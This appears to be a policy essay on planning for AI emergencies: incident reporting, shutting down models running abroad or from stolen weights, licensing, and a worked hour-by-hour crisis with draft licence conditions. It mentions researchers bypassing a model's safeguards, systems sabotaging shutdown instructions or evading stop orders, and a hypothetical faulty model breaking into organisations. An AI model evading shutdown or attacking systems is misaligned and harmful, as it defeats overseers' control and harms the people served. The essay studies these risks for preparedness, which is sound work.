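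Australia's general crisis framework assigns a lead minister to each of a list of hazards, and there are proposals to add a plan for AI crises. OpenAI's entry into the Medicare portal, which the Australian government learned of 84 days later, suggests that such a plan should first settle how incidents are reported. It could name one office that a foreign developer must call at any hour, and make that office responsible for warning whichever agency or hospital owns the affected system. This would not guarantee that the developer calls, but the developer could no longer claim that it didn't know whom to tell.

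### Copies that run abroad

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has a model that runs in a data centre in Ireland and answers calls for an ambulance service in Australia. California could order the developer to stop the model, and the developer could probably do so as easily in Ireland as at home. Such an order can reach any system the company controls, which gives California unusual influence because 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there, by the count in Newsom's order. The Australian government could not rely on the same power, and it might learn of the shutdown only when the ambulance service's system stopped working.

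The arrangement fails once a copy runs on computers outside the developer's control. If someone has stolen the model weights and rented a server in another country, California has nobody it can order to shut the model down. Al Bayan reports that the state's advisers acknowledge the difficulty of disabling models already on independent outside servers. A government could ask the country where the server is located to act, but officials there would need a law that allows it, evidence they trust and a reason to act quickly. They might also suspect the request was meant to hold back a competitor. Gruetzemacher sees only two ways to deal with a system that has established itself across borders, which are for countries to cooperate or for one to violate another's sovereignty.

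Other fields offer partial models for cooperation. After Chernobyl, governments agreed a convention requiring countries to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation to them. Countries in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime each keep a contact point open day and night to help one another with investigations, including by preserving computer evidence. With a similar network for AI, officials could pass on a warning within minutes and tell foreign counterparts which data centre to call.

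Neither convention requires a country to switch anything off at another's request. For AI, governments could agree in advance on a narrow list of cases in which each would disconnect a system on its own territory for a day or two while it examined the evidence. A country would need less trust in the one making the request to agree to a short, reversible stop than to a permanent one. The agreement would not cover servers in countries that stayed outside it, and a copy of the system that was able to move could avoid disconnection by going there.

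## A worked division of duties for a licensed AI model

A shutdown order does little about a copy that nobody can find, so some of the public's protection has to come from conditions the developer meets before releasing the model. A licence is the usual way to impose such conditions, and people have argued since at least 2023 about whether advanced AI models should need one.

### The case for and against a licence

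*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) makes an early case for licensing. A licence requires a developer to show beforehand that it meets safety standards, as companies must in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, whereas fines punish it only after it has broken the rules. A deployment licence would cover releasing a model widely. The paper also considers a development licence, because thieves can take a model before its release and developers often use models internally first. The attack on Hugging Face supports requiring a development licence, since the model behind most of the attack was internal and a deployment licence would not have covered it.

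The same paper gives several reasons for caution. It describes licensing as warranted only for the highest-risk models and possibly excessive for those of 2023. A regulator that acts too early may lock in standards that soon go out of date, and one with too few experts may come to depend on the companies it regulates. Licensing can also entrench large companies. Models have since become far more capable, which weakens the objection that licensing is excessive but not the others.

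Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against both a central regulator and rules that apply to individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon cover the wrong ones. He proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This scheme is weak for emergency planning because a hospital can suffer from a model whose developer never signed up. But Ball is probably right that rules should apply to the company, because a licence for one fixed version would need renewing with every update.

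On 12 June 2026 the American government in effect imposed a licence requirement without a licensing law. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department was probably using export control rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter.

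The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. A former White House adviser described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. The government lifted the controls 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

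The government used this power over a company without a licensing law, although opponents of licensing can cite the case as an example of arbitrary power. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a defined process for using it. Anthropic also wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases.

Recent bills mostly let a developer go ahead unless officials stop it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the triggers for an emergency order would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with stricter conditions. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or badly hurting over 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and only if a federal judge agreed,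 according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes British and American bills that would go further than licensing and ban "superintelligent" systems altogether.

A licence seems worth the burden only for the few models that could seriously harm people who never chose to use them. Whether it protects those people depends on what the developer has to demonstrate and on who carries out the remaining emergency planning duties.

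### Who does what

Suppose a regulator licenses a company to release a general-purpose model and its later updates. At any time 10,000 copies are running, 9,000 of them on the company's own computers and 900 at cloud hosts. Someone has stolen the model weights and runs the other 100 on computers that nobody has found. The customers include 50 ambulance services.

| Duty | Who leads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
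| Detect | Developer | It can compare activity across many customers |
| Classify | Developer, but the public authority may raise the class | Its staff see the evidence first, but it has a motive to play down the problem |
| Notify | Developer | It knows which hosts and direct customers have the model |
| Stop service | Developer | It can block access on its own computers without asking anyone |
| Reach partner-hosted copies | Hosts | They control the machines |
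| Warn the public | Public authority | It answers to the public and has no product to protect |
| Keep dependent services running | Deployers, with public help if many fail together | Only an ambulance service can put its own staff back on manual work |
| Restore | Developer, with the authority's consent after a shutdown order | It knows what it has repaired, but others bear the risk if it is wrong |
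| Investigate | Independent public body | The developer and the authority would be judging their own decisions |
| Pay | Developer for public planning and response, deployers for their own backups | Each can lower the cost by preparing better |

The first row leaves the authority dependent on the developer for its information. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests two remedies: inspectors based inside AI companies and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees do not know whom to call.

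Deployers should also be able to stop their own agents without waiting for the developer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. The company claims a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Developers should arguably do more of the work of keeping services running. The AI Kill Switch Act could require them to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the company now sends it to an older model. But an older model may have the same fault, so the ambulance service still needs its manual backup.

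The plan should also set the order in which access is restored, as the June restart shows. Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back on its own services on 1 July and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An ambulance service that bought the model through a cloud host could therefore wait longer than a home user of Anthropic's own services.

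Making the developer pay for the public response could tempt it to delay its first call. The authority could reduce that temptation by charging more when the call is late.

### One emergency, hour by hour

Suppose that all 10,000 copies share a fault and start breaking into outside organisations, each averaging one break-in per 100 hours of running. The developer stops its 90 percent of the copies after 30 minutes, the hosts stop another 9 percent after four hours, and nobody can reach the last 1 percent. These times are measured from when the developer recognises the problem, which is optimistic because OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks.

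| Period | Developer | Hosts | Deployers | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | Declares an emergency, calls hosts and the authority, blocks access | Find their copies | Switch to manual work | Takes the call and alerts essential services |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | Cancels passwords and describes the signs of a break-in | Shut down their copies and save the logs | Finish interrupted tasks | Warns likely targets and sends extra call handlers |
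| 4 to 24 hours | Helps trace the missing copies | Search rented machines for stolen weights | Check their own systems for intruders | Tells the public what to do and asks other countries for help |
| Days 2 to 30 | Tests a repair, then restores service in stages | Restore service after the same tests | Test the model before relying on it | Keeps response teams working and hunts for the remaining copies |

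The number of break-ins follows from the assumptions:

| Period | Copies running | New break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 10,000 | 50 |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | 1,000 | 35 |
| 4 to 24 hours | 100 | 20 |
| Days 2 to 30 | 100 | 696 |

The copies that the developer and hosts can reach stop after 49 minutes on average. After four hours, the developer can accurately report that 99 percent of all copies are off. An authority that planned around either figure would send its staff home that evening, but the 1 percent of copies that the developer and hosts cannot reach go on to cause 720 of the month's 801 break-ins.

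If a response team needs five days to restore each organisation, 24 new break-ins a day will keep 120 teams busy for as long as the missing copies run. Without those copies, the response would take 405 team-days instead of about 4,000. The external plan therefore has to be big enough to handle the copies that nobody can stop.

The same arithmetic suggests that the regulator should press the developer harder for better protection against theft than for a faster switch. Halving the developer's stopping time to 15 minutes would prevent fewer than 25 break-ins, while bringing half of the missing copies within the hosts' reach would prevent nearly 360.

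These results depend on the missing copies running for a long time. The missing copies overtake the other 99 percent only after 81 hours, so if investigators found them within a day or two, the developer's speed would matter more. The rate of break-ins would probably fall as organisations repaired their weaknesses. But if the missing copies doubled every day, there would be 12,800 of them after a week, more than the number running when the emergency began.

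The ambulance services lose the model because the developer and hosts succeed in stopping it, and they must manage without it until it returns. The amount of help they need therefore does not depend on the unreachable share. If the stop lasted 18 days, as the one in June did, the 50 services would need their 200 extra call handlers for that long.

The authority also has to decide whether repaired copies may return to service while stolen ones are still running. Gruetzemacher would have responders eliminate the threat first, but here keeping the repaired service off would not stop the thief. The authority could reasonably let it return once testers had confirmed that the fault was gone and the stolen copies could not use the service.

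### The same model with downloadable weights

Suppose the developer had published the weights. It runs only 100 of the 10,000 copies itself, and cloud hosts can find and stop another 900. The remaining 9,000 would cause 90 break-ins an hour, and handling those would take 10,800 response teams. No public authority could keep that many ready, so the most important licence condition has to apply before release.

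Downloaded copies might not all fail together, because their users modify them and no single company updates them. A more likely emergency is that someone finds a dangerous use for the model after thousands of people have it. The developer could publish a safer version but could not make anyone install it.

Before release, the regulator would need to see how the model behaves without its safeguards, because people who hold the weights can often remove those safeguards with very little computing power, as Ball notes. The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for some months first, while the developer can still withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues compare withholding a dangerous model's weights to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it.

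Limiting downloads to approved people gives much weaker protection. Meta did this in February 2023 with its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

Delay also has drawbacks, because open models help researchers and smaller companies. Hugging Face relied on one to analyse the July attack. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risks, though he accepted that this could change.

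A national licence also cannot stop a foreign release. The Chinese company Moonshot released a capable model under a permissive licence in the week that Anthropic withdrew its models, and another company, Z.ai, released a model with downloadable weights days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concludes that export controls can gain time but cannot provide safety.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that only publishes weights. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers only companies that offer their system through a hosted service or programming interface and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill's text, on Congressman Ted Lieu's website (2026), also exempts companies that provide a system only for non-commercial use.

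In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license". If the licences needed regular renewal, officials could refuse to renew those for a thief's chips, which would stop stolen copies that the developer cannot reach. But existing chips, which work without a licence, would remain in use for years, and whoever issued the licences would gain great power over other people's computers.

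### Three draft conditions

A licence can easily end up testing paperwork. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defines a developer's "frontier AI framework" as its "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. A developer could have excellent protocols and still be unable to stop its model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may meet the official minimum and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The following drafts are meant to make the developer demonstrate what it can do, but a determined company could still satisfy each of them on paper.

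**A tested plan.** *The developer must be able to stop every copy on its own computers within 30 minutes and every copy at a partner host within four hours. It must demonstrate this before release, and every year afterwards at a time the regulator chooses.*

A developer could run the demonstration on a small test system with a cooperative model and leave its least responsive host off the list. The regulator should therefore pick some live copies of the model from the hosts' billing records and watch the machines directly rather than rely on a dashboard.

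**A notification time.** *Within one hour of the first record of a listed warning sign, the developer must telephone the public authority and every host, even if it does not know the cause.*

The developer could comply on paper by defining the warning signs so narrowly that none appears, or by reporting so many trivial alarms that officials stop paying attention. An inspector can check for both by comparing a sample of the developer's logs with its calls to officials. One hour is strict compared with the 72 hours in Illinois's new law (Mondaq, *Illinois SB 315*), but in the worked emergency 153 break-ins would have occurred by the 72-hour mark.

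**A joint exercise.** *Every year the developer must practise stopping and restoring the model with its hosts, the public authority and some of the essential services that use it. The scenario must include copies that nobody can reach, and an outside evaluator must publish the faults it finds.*

The participants could meet this condition with a two-hour discussion, scheduled months ahead, in which they simply assume that everyone would answer the telephone. A better exercise would have ambulance staff sort simulated calls without the model and officials decide what to do on the second day. The evaluator should also check whether anyone has corrected last year's faults.

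### Whether the licence should wait for a public plan

The worked emergency gives a strong reason not to let the developer start until the public authority has a plan. Even if the developer met all three conditions, most of the harm would come after the first four hours, when the authority has to lead. Without a plan, the authority would have to recruit response teams and look up hospitals' telephone numbers during the emergency. As with reactors, a company that could not start without the plan would also have a reason to help the authority write it.

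Governments might not write an emergency plan unprompted. The British government recently rejected the idea of a power to switch off a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would use such a power in the United States, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

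If a licence had to wait for a government's emergency plan, that government could block the model by doing nothing, much as Suffolk County's refusal to plan held up Shoreham. The danger is greater if the government is already in dispute with the developer. When the June order took effect, Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. No single authority's plan would be enough either, because the model might serve people in dozens of countries, and waiting for all of them would give each one a veto.

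A compromise is possible because AI emergency plans need not be as specific as those for reactors. A county planning for a reactor accident has to consider its own roads, but the contact lists, warning systems and response teams for one AI model would be largely the same for the next. The licensing country could therefore write one plan for all the models it licenses, with a legal deadline for finishing it. Other countries would still need their own plans, but licensing would not depend on those plans being finished.

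Until then, a hosted model could start with a limited number of customers, none of them essential services, much as a new American reactor may test at low power based on its on-site plan alone. If the government missed its deadline, the regulator could consider a substitute plan from the developer. The developer could hire response teams and pay for warning systems, but it could not order a foreign-owned data centre to disconnect a server.

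Downloadable weights should not be licensed until the public plan is ready, because the developer cannot release them to a few customers and take them back if something goes wrong. This would let a slow government delay an open model that might have been harmless. Legislators could limit the delay by letting the developer ask a court to set a deadline for the plan.
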